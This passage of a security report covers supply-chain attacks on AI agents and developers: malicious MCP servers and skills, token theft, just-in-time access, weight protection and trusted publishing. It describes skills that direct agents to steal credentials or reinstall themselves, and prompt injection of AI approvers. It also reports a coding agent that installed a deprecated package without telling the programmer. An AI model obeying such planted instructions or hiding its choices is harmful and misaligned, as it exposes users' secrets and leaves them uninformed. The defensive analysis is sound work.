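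The best-known malicious MCP server is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name. In version 1.0.16 he added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to his own address. Postmark says it was not involved and had not published its own server on npm, which left the name free.

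The security company Koi, which found the extra line, says the tool earned its users' trust over 15 clean versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September, so that trust would have been built in about two days. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were affected by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use. ThaiCERT gives 1,643 downloads in total. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but installed copies would have kept copying emails.

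A pinned version would have protected users who already had a clean copy. But pinning works less well for agent tools than for ordinary packages. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that the security company Corelight found that pinned MCP servers still fetched new versions of their dependencies. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents requested the pinned commit of a plugin but never checked that they had received it.

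Pinning also doesn't help if the harmful text is outside the pinned files. In June, AIR published a harmless skill that sent agents to a web page the company controlled. The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, and AIR then changed the page. The skill's own files never changed, so their hashes would still have matched. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The demonstration collected only email addresses.

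Still, most malicious tools may be malicious from the start. Ox Security reports that 82% were already malicious in the first version it observed, which may not be the first version published. A buyer who watches only for changes would miss these tools.

### How many malicious skills there are

Several teams have confirmed malicious skills in public skill registries. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries. The Hacker News (2026) reports Koi's smaller audit of ClawHub, the skill store for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers.

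| Search | Skills searched | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues, three registries | About 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |

Koi's percentage is so high because one campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 skills. The attackers registered as developers and uploaded skills in bulk, with instructions to first install a "prerequisite" that was really a program that steals passwords from Macs. The Chinese security company Antiy later linked 1,184 skills to the campaign, according to SC Media. Mass uploads affect other counts too. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their malicious skills to a single attacker who imitated well-known brands.

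These percentages count listings, so they are a poor guide to how many people install a malicious skill. In August 2026 Zenity (2026), which sells security for agents, described a malicious skill that had more than 250,000 installs, was among the 150 most popular on its registry and had gone undetected for several months. Attackers had cloned existing skills, waited for the copies to gain downloads and then added instructions to collect cloud credentials and remote-login keys. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gives 1.7 million installs for one family of skills, but that figure counts repeated installs by the same people, and Zenity couldn't say how many victims there were.

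Registry checks miss many of these skills. Of the 400 in *MalSkills*, 262 came from three registries that advertise security checks. Zenity runs each skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials and watches what the agent does. This catches behaviour that no scanner can detect from the text, but it would not have caught AIR's skill before the web page changed.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users have to delete installed copies themselves. Deleting the folder may not be enough, because one skill instructed the agent to add a line to its permanent instructions to reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. It is safer to check those instructions before deleting the folder.

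### Coding agents and their add-ons

Attackers also target programmers' tools. On 29 October 2026, malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were available for about 11 hours through the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. They collected information about the user's machine and tried to install a backdoor. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* estimates that the attack affected up to 5,000 users.

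Coding agents also install tools for themselves, sometimes ones that nobody maintains. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions in which a programmer asked for a GitHub tool and the agent chose an abandoned one that it apparently knew from its training data. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the programmer.

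One of the abandoned servers, which lets an agent control a web browser, has a flaw that allows a prompt injection to run any command on the machine. Glow Labs, which found the flaw, knew of no attacks. The maintainers won't fix it. The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Like other tools on programmers' laptops, they don't appear in a project's list of dependencies, so a company has to search the laptops for them or allow agents to install only from a list that a person has approved.

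### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, by giving it OAuth tokens, which let one online service act inside another without a password. Drift therefore held tokens that gave access to hundreds of companies' data.

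The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. When CyberScoop reported on the statement, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers first got into the GitHub account.

Google's account of the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large numbers of Salesforce records and searched them for cloud keys and passwords. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations might be affected, and 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were.

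One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, whose records the attackers could read from 12 to 17 August. The stolen data included the text of support cases, into which customers sometimes paste keys and logs. Cloudflare searched its copy of the data, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. It told customers, some of whom had presumably never heard of Drift, to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

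The attackers used valid tokens, so Salesforce had no flaw to patch. They also stole refresh tokens, which a service uses to obtain new access tokens, so a short expiry on the access tokens alone wouldn't have stopped them. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own IP addresses might have stopped them, since nearly all the attacker addresses that Google published belong to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

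Google's first advisory, on 26 August, was too narrow because it covered only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. When a connected vendor reports a breach, the customer should revoke every credential the vendor holds without waiting for a complete list of those affected.

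### Contractors who handle data and models

AI developers often pay other firms to label training examples or grade a model's answers. Smith and Ingram count this work among the weak points of AI development because it depends on outside data and tools, and on people the developer doesn't employ. A break-in at such a firm can expose unpublished training data. An insider can also tamper with the labels, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which wrong labels alone were enough to plant a backdoor.

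The developer can mix in examples whose correct labels it already knows and have two firms label the same sample. These checks catch careless work and widespread tampering, but probably not a few wrong labels on rare examples. If a contractor tests a model before its release, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give each tester a separate account and close the accounts when the job ends. Anyone who steals an account can still use the model until somebody notices.

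### Hardware and firmware

Processors handle a model's weights and its users' questions, usually in unencrypted form. Firmware, the software built into a device, starts before the operating system, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of that system. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. In an AI processor, it could, in principle, corrupt a model, give it a backdoor or leak information.

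Researchers have demonstrated some hardware attacks. In the Hermes attack, published in 2021, they reconstructed entire models by recording the unencrypted traffic between a graphics processor and the rest of the computer, which required physical access to the machine. Others have extracted information about models through side channels, which are indirect signs such as patterns of memory use. Smith and Ingram's hardware examples all come from academic research. On this evidence, a Trojan in the chips that AI companies buy remains conjecture, though the buyer would find one very hard to detect.

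Hardware attestation lets a customer check part of this. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of its firmware and settings. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a private key from the manufacturer. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with approved values.

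A correct answer is good evidence that a genuine chip started with the expected firmware. That evidence depends on the manufacturer having kept its keys safe, and it doesn't rule out a flaw in the firmware or a Trojan in the circuits. For a small shop that rents its servers, stolen tokens are a far more likely problem.

### What to ask, and what to contain

Ox Security suggests that buyers of agent tools ask who controls a tool, whether they can verify the code it runs and whether they will know when that code changes. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where buyers can't verify the code. The table adds questions for the other suppliers.

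| Supplier | Question for the supplier | Risk the buyer can only contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or skill on the buyer's machine | Where is the official source, and does the package match it? | Text that misleads the model |
| Remote tool | Will you announce changes to descriptions and addresses? | Malicious code on the supplier's computers |
| Connected service | Which of our tokens do you hold, and can we revoke them ourselves? | A break-in at the supplier |
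| Data contractor | Who can see our data, and who labelled each example? | A few deliberately wrong labels |
| Hosting company | Can we run attestation ourselves? | A flaw or Trojan inside the chip |

A buyer has to take a supplier's answers on trust unless it can test them. A useful test is to revoke a connected service's token on a quiet day and see what stops working and how long it takes, since the buyer may later have to revoke one quickly.

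A simple way to contain this attack is to limit what the model receives from the courier. The shop's own code can ask for the parcel's status, accept only a delivery date and one of six fixed status words, and discard the rest. A hostile courier could still lie about a parcel, but it couldn't send the model instructions.

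## Giving people temporary access

Even when a company limits what each supplier can reach, its own engineers' laptops still run suppliers' code all day. Malware on a laptop can use whatever permissions the engineer has at the time, so giving engineers fewer permissions on ordinary days limits the damage it can do.

Suppose an AI company has fifty engineers and keeps the weights of an unreleased model in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One of the files is damaged, and an engineer has to replace it. Azure's tool for just-in-time (JIT) access is Privileged Identity Management (PIM). Google Cloud and AWS have tools that work similarly.

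### One request from start to finish

A role is a named set of permissions, and an administrator decides in advance who is eligible for each one. Eligible engineers can request a role but don't have its permissions yet. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* explains that eligibility can have an end date, so that people who change jobs don't stay eligible indefinitely. Role settings don't carry down from a higher level to a lower one. If a company requires approval to use a role across its whole Azure subscription, that rule doesn't apply to an engineer who is eligible for the role in only one group of resources inside it.

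The engineer picks the role, asks for two hours and writes that she is replacing a damaged file. The company can also require a ticket number, which identifies the problem report, but PIM doesn't check that the ticket exists. A thief can invent both the reason and the ticket number, but they are still useful because the approver can check them and a reviewer can later compare them with what she did.

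Next she proves her identity again. But under PIM's ordinary setting, a user who passed a second-factor check earlier in the session may not have to repeat it. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) describes how its testers used a token stolen after such a check to activate a role that controls the company's sign-in rules. They asked for five hours, gave "CAP Change" as the reason, and then switched off the policy that required a second factor.

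A stricter setting requires a new sign-in at every activation, but this has gaps too. Microsoft says one sign-in also covers any other role the user activates in the next ten minutes. Compass Security warns that a thief can still activate a role with a stolen token less than five minutes old. In its tests, a rule that accepted activations only from trusted network addresses or devices prevented this.

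PIM then emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to answer. Approvers can't approve their own requests, and the first one to respond decides the outcome.

The engineer can now change files in that storage account and nowhere else. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* explains that a requester can also limit the request to the roles and resources she needs, schedule it up to seven days ahead, and end it early. If she finishes the repair in forty minutes, she should end her access then.

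The permission expires after two hours. The record should show who asked for access, why, who approved it, when it began and ended, and what the engineer did with it. Recording her actions often takes extra work. By default, AWS's temporary-access tool, TEAM, logs management operations, such as changing a server's settings, but not reads of stored data, according to AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations*. If a company kept this default, its log would not show that somebody had downloaded the weights.

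### Privileged hours and the waiting thief

With standing access, the fifty engineers have the permission for a total of 50 × 24 × 365 = 438,000 hours a year. If each engineer instead gets three two-hour grants a month, the total falls to 50 × 3 × 2 × 12 = 3,600 hours, a reduction of more than 99%.

That figure is a good guide to the risk from a thief who has to act immediately, but many thieves can wait. If an engineer's requests arrive at random, the chance that a thief on her machine meets at least one grant is

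1 − e^(−r(t + d))

where r is the average number of requests a day, t is the number of days the thief stays, and d is the length of a grant in days. The formula includes d because a grant may already be running when the thief arrives. Three requests a month make r about 0.099, and two hours make d about 0.083.

| Time the thief stays on one engineer's machine | Chance of meeting a grant |
|---|---|
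| A single moment | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 10% |
| 7 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 75% |
| 30 days | 95% |

Cutting the grants to one hour would halve the hours of privileged access but leave the thief's chance of finding an active grant within 14 days at 75%. To counter a patient thief, the company has to detect the intrusion sooner, reduce the number of requests or make each grant less valuable. A supply-chain attack can also reach several machines at once. If it reaches ten engineers' machines, the thief's chance of finding an active grant within a day is about 66%.

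Real requests tend to cluster. If an engineer made all three of her requests on one fixed day each month, the thief's chance over 14 days would be about 46%. She might make several requests during a week on call, and the thief's chance would then be much higher.

The thief may not need to stay on the machine. Compass Security describes a refresh token stolen from an ordinary Microsoft Teams session. Such a token can remain valid for up to 90 days, and the thief can keep renewing it. The thief couldn't activate the administrator role, because that required a second factor. But once the account's owner had activated it, the thief's next renewed token carried the role's permissions.

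PIM checks the user only at activation. Microsoft acknowledges that somebody can activate a role on an approved device and then use the role from a different one. Microsoft suggests applying the device rule directly to eligible users, so that it also covers their other sign-ins.

### Choosing the length and scope

PIM lets a company set the maximum length of a grant from one to 24 hours. Google Cloud lets it set a maximum from 30 minutes to seven days (*Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*). Short grants leave less time for misuse, but an engineer who loses access halfway through a repair may leave the system in a worse state than she found it. She also has to ask again, which makes more work for the approvers.

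Compass Security recommends that access last at most two to four hours for the most powerful roles and 10 to 12 hours for roles that staff use all day, such as help desk roles. It found maximums above four hours in many of the companies it assessed, though it gives no counts. Users could choose a shorter time but often kept the default. A company should therefore set the default to the time that most tasks take and let people ask for more when they need it.

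A narrow scope limits the damage from both mistakes and theft. Unlike a shorter grant, it also reduces what a thief can gain by waiting for access to be granted. But somebody has to define the narrow roles and keep them up to date, and engineers have to know which one to request. Bistolfi and colleagues argue that companies make their data roles too broad for fear of slowing people down. They offer no figures, but the explanation is plausible.

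OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a search tool meant to make narrow roles easier to find. GPT-4 suggested roles that would give access to a particular resource, and people checked the role because the model might suggest the wrong one.

Permission to change permissions needs particular care. An engineer who has it for an hour could create an account with permanent access that would still work after her own grant expired. People who manage sign-in rules pose a similar risk, because they can remove the conditions for activating a role. Microsoft advises companies to treat these people as highly privileged.

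### Choosing who or what approves

At three requests each a month, the fifty engineers make 1,800 requests a year, or about seven every working day. If each request takes five minutes to approve, approvers spend 150 hours a year on them. If engineers also wait 20 minutes for each answer, they lose another 600 hours, unless they have other work to do while they wait.

Requiring human approval for everything also leads approvers to stop reading requests, because so many are routine. Compass Security recommends human approval for the most powerful roles and automatic approval for everyday ones, and says both should require a stated reason and a new sign-in. If only a tenth of the company's requests needed a person, the approvers would see three or four a week and could consider each one.

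Automatic rules can handle requests at any hour and avoid the fatigue of human approvers. Google Cloud lets a program or an AI agent approve requests, for example after checking the ticket, whereas Microsoft doesn't let programs approve them. But a thief with the engineer's account can probably open a ticket too. An AI agent that reads the stated reason for a request is also open to prompt injection, because the thief may have written that reason, so a fixed rule is safer wherever one is enough.

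A colleague on the same team can usually approve a request fastest and is the most likely to notice when it makes no sense. But colleagues trade favours, and they often install the same packages, so one attack may compromise both the requester's and the approver's accounts. Someone from the security team is more independent but knows less about the work. Approvers in PIM don't need a privileged role, so the company can choose people whose accounts would otherwise be of little use to an attacker. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, which helps when one is away.

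Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes how one software company handles access when approvers are unavailable. Engineers need approval from a peer or manager during business hours, but get full access without approval during on-call hours. This avoids delaying repairs, but someone who steals an on-call engineer's account can also get full access by waiting until those hours. The company could reduce this risk by giving on-call staff access only to the systems they are responsible for.

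For the company with fifty engineers, these settings would be a reasonable start:

| Access | Maximum length | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read server logs without customer data | A working day | Automatic |
| Read customers' payment records | One hour | One colleague |
| Change files in the weight storage | Two hours | Two people besides the engineer |
| Change sign-in or approval rules | One hour | Two people, one from the security team |

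### How temporary access fails

When people approve requests by reflex, the records show a long run of requests with no refusals, many of them approved within seconds and with stated reasons such as "fix" or "work". The company can test for this by occasionally sending a harmless request with a reason that makes no sense. If somebody approves it, the best remedy is usually to send the approvers fewer requests.

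Temporary access also fails when engineers keep renewing it. Someone who takes an eight-hour grant every working day has privileged access for about 2,000 hours a year, compared with 72 in the earlier calculation. A seven-day grant renewed every week is effectively standing access, but requires more paperwork. Back-to-back grants of the same role to the same person are easy to find, and may mean that the engineer needs a permanent but much narrower permission for the routine part of her job.

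The company can find scopes that are too wide by comparing each role's permissions with the ones people have used over several months. Google Cloud, which has a tool for identifying excessive permissions, suggests moving them to temporary grants as an alternative to removing them. This suits permissions that somebody needs twice a year.

A session can also last longer than the grant. AWS's tool sets the two lengths separately, so an engineer can start a session just before her grant ends and keep working. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, a session can last up to 12 hours, even if an administrator disables the user in the meantime. In the worst case, each two-hour grant would give 14 hours of access, and 1,800 grants a year would give 25,200 privileged hours instead of 3,600. With the default one-hour sessions, the worst case is 5,400 hours.

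AWS's pages differ on what happens when someone revokes temporary access while it is in use. *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* states that a signed-in user loses access immediately, but AWS warns in its description of TEAM that open sessions may continue until they expire. A company should test this with a real session before it has to cut off an attacker. The safe order, according to AWS's *Revoke user access*, is to first add a rule that denies the user everything, which also blocks open sessions, and then remove the user's permissions.

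If requests take too long, engineers will find ways to avoid them. They may create a permanent key during a grant or keep a copy of the data on a laptop. The company then has standing access again, but in places it doesn't monitor. Signs of this include keys created during grants, privileged actions that match no grant, and teams that almost never request access although their work requires it. Punishing engineers for these workarounds tends to make them hide them better, so it is more useful to measure how long they wait for access and shorten the wait.

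Finally, the tool itself may have a flaw. AWS's *Issue with Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)* (2025) reported that a user could alter a valid request and fake its approval. AWS fixed this in version 1.2.2, but customers had to install the update themselves. A JIT tool belongs near the top of a company's supplier inventory because whoever controls it can give themselves any permission it manages. The company also needs another way to get access when the tool is down.

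### Two-person approval for model weights

Model weights justify stricter rules than most data because a thief needs to copy them only once, and a company can't make a stolen model useless by replacing it, as it can with a stolen key. The usual rule is to require two people to approve access, but this fails if an attacker controls both accounts, as happened at LiteLLM, or if one administrator can switch the rule off. Approvers should use separate, well-protected devices, and any change to the rule should need the same approval as access to the weights.

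Some companies will want two approvers in addition to the engineer. Microsoft's *Lab 26* points out that PIM can't require this, because the first approver to respond decides the request. Google Cloud allows two rounds of approval with up to five approvals in each, but warns that a request will never go through if the company requires three approvals from a group of two people.

The approvers agree before the work starts, so they can't know what the engineer will do with her two hours of access. Approving a specific action is safer. In the example, she only needs to replace one damaged file with a good copy. A program could do that once two people had approved the file and its destination, and she would never be able to download the weights.

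When people have to read weights, a short grant protects them better if transfer speed is also limited. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, copying them takes about 28 hours. A thief could copy about 7% of the file during a two-hour grant and would need fourteen such grants to get it all. Training jobs have to load the whole file quickly, so they need different rules.

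### What OpenAI says it does

In 2024, OpenAI described how it controlled staff access to model weights on its research infrastructure, which ran on Azure. A service it had built, AccessManager, sent each request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to storage containing weights needed approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless renewed. OpenAI also blocked outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations, which would hinder a thief who had obtained a valid grant. It allowed some exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate, because researchers needed to change the infrastructure quickly.

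OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* formally commits the company to similar measures. OpenAI publishes it to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to summarise its security arrangements under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For unreleased weights, the framework lists encryption, multi-factor sign-in, multi-party approval and detailed logging. Only authorised staff may access the weights through software interfaces, and OpenAI limits the rate of access and regularly reviews who has it. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity.

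The framework leaves out how many people must approve a request, how long a grant lasts and how often the reviews happen. So an outsider couldn't tell whether an eight-hour grant approved by one manager and one colleague met the commitment. OpenAI commits to reassessing the framework at least once every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days.

In July 2026, an incident involving Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its models. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment, partly to reduce standing privileges. Some standing privileges had evidently survived the 2024 arrangements or appeared since. OpenAI gave no figures and didn't specify whether the privileges belonged to staff or to programs.

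OpenAI has named several tests of its security but published little about the results. By 2024, an outside consultancy had tried to break into its research environment, and OpenAI's own red team, staff who act as attackers, was testing it too. The framework adds security audits and certification under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. These give some assurance that a company operates the controls it describes, but they don't show whether a capable attacker could get around them.

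OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more demanding test, in which teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside the research systems. This tests whether a model can get out, but a good result would be little evidence about the security of staff access to weights, because a thief who has taken over an engineer's account starts with valid permissions. A regulator or large customer could ask OpenAI how many people have standing access to unreleased weights, what share of requests the approvers refuse, and how far the last red team got with an engineer's stolen account.

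## Giving build pipelines and AI agents temporary credentials

Build pipelines and AI agents need access too, often when nobody is awake to approve a request, and they can't pass a second-factor check. Many companies therefore give them permanent tokens, such as the PyPI token that attackers stole from LiteLLM's pipeline in March 2026. A program can use temporary credentials instead, if another system can confirm which program is requesting them.

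### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing lets a pipeline release packages without storing a publishing token. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes the original version on PyPI, and npm has offered it since July 2025. Suppose the online shop publishes a small package on npm and builds it with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists what the build service should do. Publishing then takes five steps:

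1. A maintainer registers a rule with npm, which names the GitHub organisation, the repository and the workflow file that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which repository, workflow and branch is running.
3. The workflow sends this token to npm, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the rule.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing token that works for this package and expires within minutes.
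5. The pipeline uploads the package and discards the token.

This is an example of workload identity, in which a platform confirms the identity of a running program so that the program doesn't need its own secret. Pipelines can log in to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud with the same GitHub identity tokens.

A software team that uses trusted publishing no longer has a permanent token for a thief to find. Optimism, a blockchain developer that made the switch in 2026, argues that rotating tokens can't achieve this, because a thief can use a stolen token until the next rotation. If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing, the attackers who targeted it in March would have had to publish from inside the pipeline while it was running.

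The registry still has to trust GitHub, everyone who can change the workflow and all the code that runs in it. PyPI limits publishing tokens to 15 minutes, but its *Security model and considerations* advises maintainers to guard the workflow as carefully as they would a token. It also warns that the rules belong to the project, so if a maintainer leaves, any rule they registered keeps working until somebody deletes it.

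### TanStack: malware inside the build

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript packages for building websites. Its maintainers published a *Postmortem* on 11 May 2026, the day of the attack, explaining how an outsider used their pipeline without stealing a password or a permanent token.

The attacker sent a pull request, a proposed change to a repository, from a personal copy of TanStack's code. GitHub held most of the automatic checks for a maintainer's approval. But one workflow, which measured the size of the packages, used a trigger called pull_request_target that skips this approval. It ran the attacker's code with access to a cache of downloaded packages that the release workflow also used. The code put altered files in the cache. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

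Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cache, and the malware in it took the identity token from the build program's memory. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malware published packages anyway. The same thing happened in a second run six minutes later, and together the two runs produced 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

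The malware used the token to publish the first malicious packages about five minutes after the first run began and eight seconds before it ended. TanStack's attacker extracted such tokens from memory, so npm's current claim that they "cannot be extracted or reused" is wrong about extraction.

The packages also had valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that npm's provenance meets its Level 2. Level 3 also requires that one build can't poison another's cache and that code in the build can't reach the signing identity. Customers could not have detected the attack from the provenance, but TanStack could have noticed that failed runs were publishing packages. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have detected the attack within minutes. Instead, an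 outside researcher reported it about half an hour after the first release. The maintainers then had to wait for npm's staff to remove most of the packages, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on.

PyPI recommends building and publishing in separate jobs. The publishing job should only collect the finished files and upload them, and no other job should be able to request an identity token. npm's sample workflow, by contrast, turns off caching but installs dependencies, builds, tests and publishes in one job, so a malicious dependency could request a token there. Even with separate jobs, malware in the build job can alter the files before the publishing job collects them.

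The campaign spread to more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, which Python programs use to connect to Mistral's models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the attack involved one developer's device. Version 2.4.6 of mistralai stole credentials when a program on Linux loaded it, and it was on PyPI for about three hours.

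Mistral's project normally used trusted publishing, but GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that this upload bypassed the release pipeline. PyPI presumably still accepted another credential that the attacker had. A team that adopts trusted publishing should therefore revoke its old publishing tokens. On npm, maintainers can also set a package to reject permanent tokens.

### A rule that trusted a name

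Suppose Anna registers an npm publishing rule for the repository anna/parcel-tools, then renames her GitHub account. A stranger could take the name anna, create a repository called parcel-tools and add a workflow file with the right name. GitHub would correctly confirm that the workflow was running in anna/parcel-tools, and npm would let the stranger publish Anna's package.

The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 npm packages open to this attack, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Together, the packages had over a million downloads a month. GitHub gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm compared only the names. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. Nobody knows whether criminals had used the attack.

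Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new rule now expires unless the pipeline publishes within 48 hours, and that first release ties the rule to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether older rules have the same protection. A maintainer with an older rule can delete it, create a new one and publish within 48 hours.

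Pipelines that log in to cloud services had a similar problem, because the cloud provider might also check only a name. GitHub (2026) announced in April that it would add the permanent numbers to the part of the token that cloud providers usually check. Its first format joined the name and number with a hyphen. BoostSecurity explains that an attacker could register an organisation whose name matched the victim's joined name and number. An organisation named shop-123 could pass for one named shop with the number 123. GitHub now uses an @ sign, which prevents this. Repositories created before 15 July 2026 keep the old format unless somebody switches them, according to the UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects*. The cloud provider's rule has to change at the same time, or it will no longer match.

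### Attackers who can edit the workflow

On 1 June 2026, someone with access to a Red Hat maintainer's GitHub account published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages. The main branch was protected, so the attacker created temporary branches and added a workflow file with the name npm expected. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) found that the nine recovered branches had existed for 1 to 73 seconds, long enough for GitHub to start the workflow.

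npm's rule covers the name of the workflow file, but not its contents or its branch, and PyPI's works the same way. The packages had valid provenance, which recorded the temporary branch for anyone who checked. BoostSecurity inferred Red Hat's settings from the success of the attack. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms only that a compromised account pushed unauthorised changes.

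Maintainers can prevent this by adding a GitHub environment to the publishing rule. An environment is a named set of conditions that a job must meet, such as running from a protected branch. npm checks the environment's name and GitHub enforces the conditions.

A branch condition doesn't stop an attacker who can change the main branch. In September, someone used a maintainer's account to release a malicious version of dforge-mcp, an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker edited three lines of the release workflow so that any change to the main branch would start it. The malicious version had valid provenance and was the latest release for about 36 minutes. The security company CloudSEK recommends an alert for any change to what starts a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have come 14 minutes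 before the workflow was able to publish.

With staged publishing, which npm made generally available in May 2026, the pipeline uploads a package to a queue, and the package becomes public only when a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A workflow can't use its identity token to give this approval. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a malware scan must also finish first. In August, InfoQ (2026) described adoption as uneven.

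The table assumes that npm accepts only staged packages from the pipeline and that the attacker doesn't have a maintainer's second factor.

| Attack | Separate publishing job | Protected branch required | Maintainer approves each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack: malware in the build | Protects the token, not the files | No protection | Protected |
| Reused repository name | No protection | No protection | Protected |
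| Red Hat: temporary branches | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| dforge-mcp: changes to the main branch | No protection | No protection | Protected |

A branch condition doesn't help against a reused name because the attacker owns the new repository and can create an environment with the same name there. In every row, approval works only if the maintainer notices that something is wrong. A maintainer who started a release might easily approve it even if the package was poisoned.

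A shorter token lifetime would not have stopped any of these attacks. At Red Hat, the attacker started new workflows for more than nine hours, and each could request its own token. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can reuse a stolen credential, but it doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a process that is allowed to request new ones. A company also has to control who can change that process and what the process is allowed to do.

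### Why an agent needs its own identity

Programmers often let an AI agent use their own GitHub token because it is already on their laptop. The agent can then do everything the programmer can. The audit log records both under one name, and revoking the token cuts off the programmer as well. LiteLLM made this mistake when it gave its agent platform an owner's token.

An agent with its own account can have narrower permissions, and its owner can switch it off separately. The log should also record who gave the agent its task. In *April Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer, both executives at LiteLLM, expected many organisations to treat such records as a compliance requirement.

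Anyone can write any author name on a code change. The malicious change in the TanStack attack listed its author as "claude", with an email address that the attacker had invented. An investigator should therefore check GitHub's separate record of which account logged in to upload the change. For an agent on a company's own servers, the hosting platform can confirm the identity of the running program, as GitHub does for a workflow.

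The agent's own token still needs protection, because agents install a lot of software that could read it. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine, not counting the packages' dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). Bloom sells security products, so its estimate may be high, but even a much lower number would be more than most people review.

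### A broker that keeps the key

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key for the agent. The agent requests an action, such as opening a particular pull request, and the broker either performs it or refuses. Malware on the agent's machine then has no key to copy. The malware can still send requests in the agent's name, so the broker has to check each action as well as the sender's identity.

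He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a broker for agents that change cloud systems. In their example, an agent wants to open a firewall port to an internal network. A separate admission service decides whether company policy allows this. If so, it signs a certificate that describes the exact change, and the agent presents the certificate to the broker. The broker acts only if all eight of these conditions hold:

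| Condition | What the broker checks |
|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service signed the certificate |
| Match | The action, target and settings are the approved ones |
| Time | The certificate hasn't expired |
| Policy | The company's policy is still the same version |
| Revocation | Nobody has cancelled the certificate |
| Drift | The target hasn't changed too much since the approval |
| Replay | Nobody has used the certificate before |
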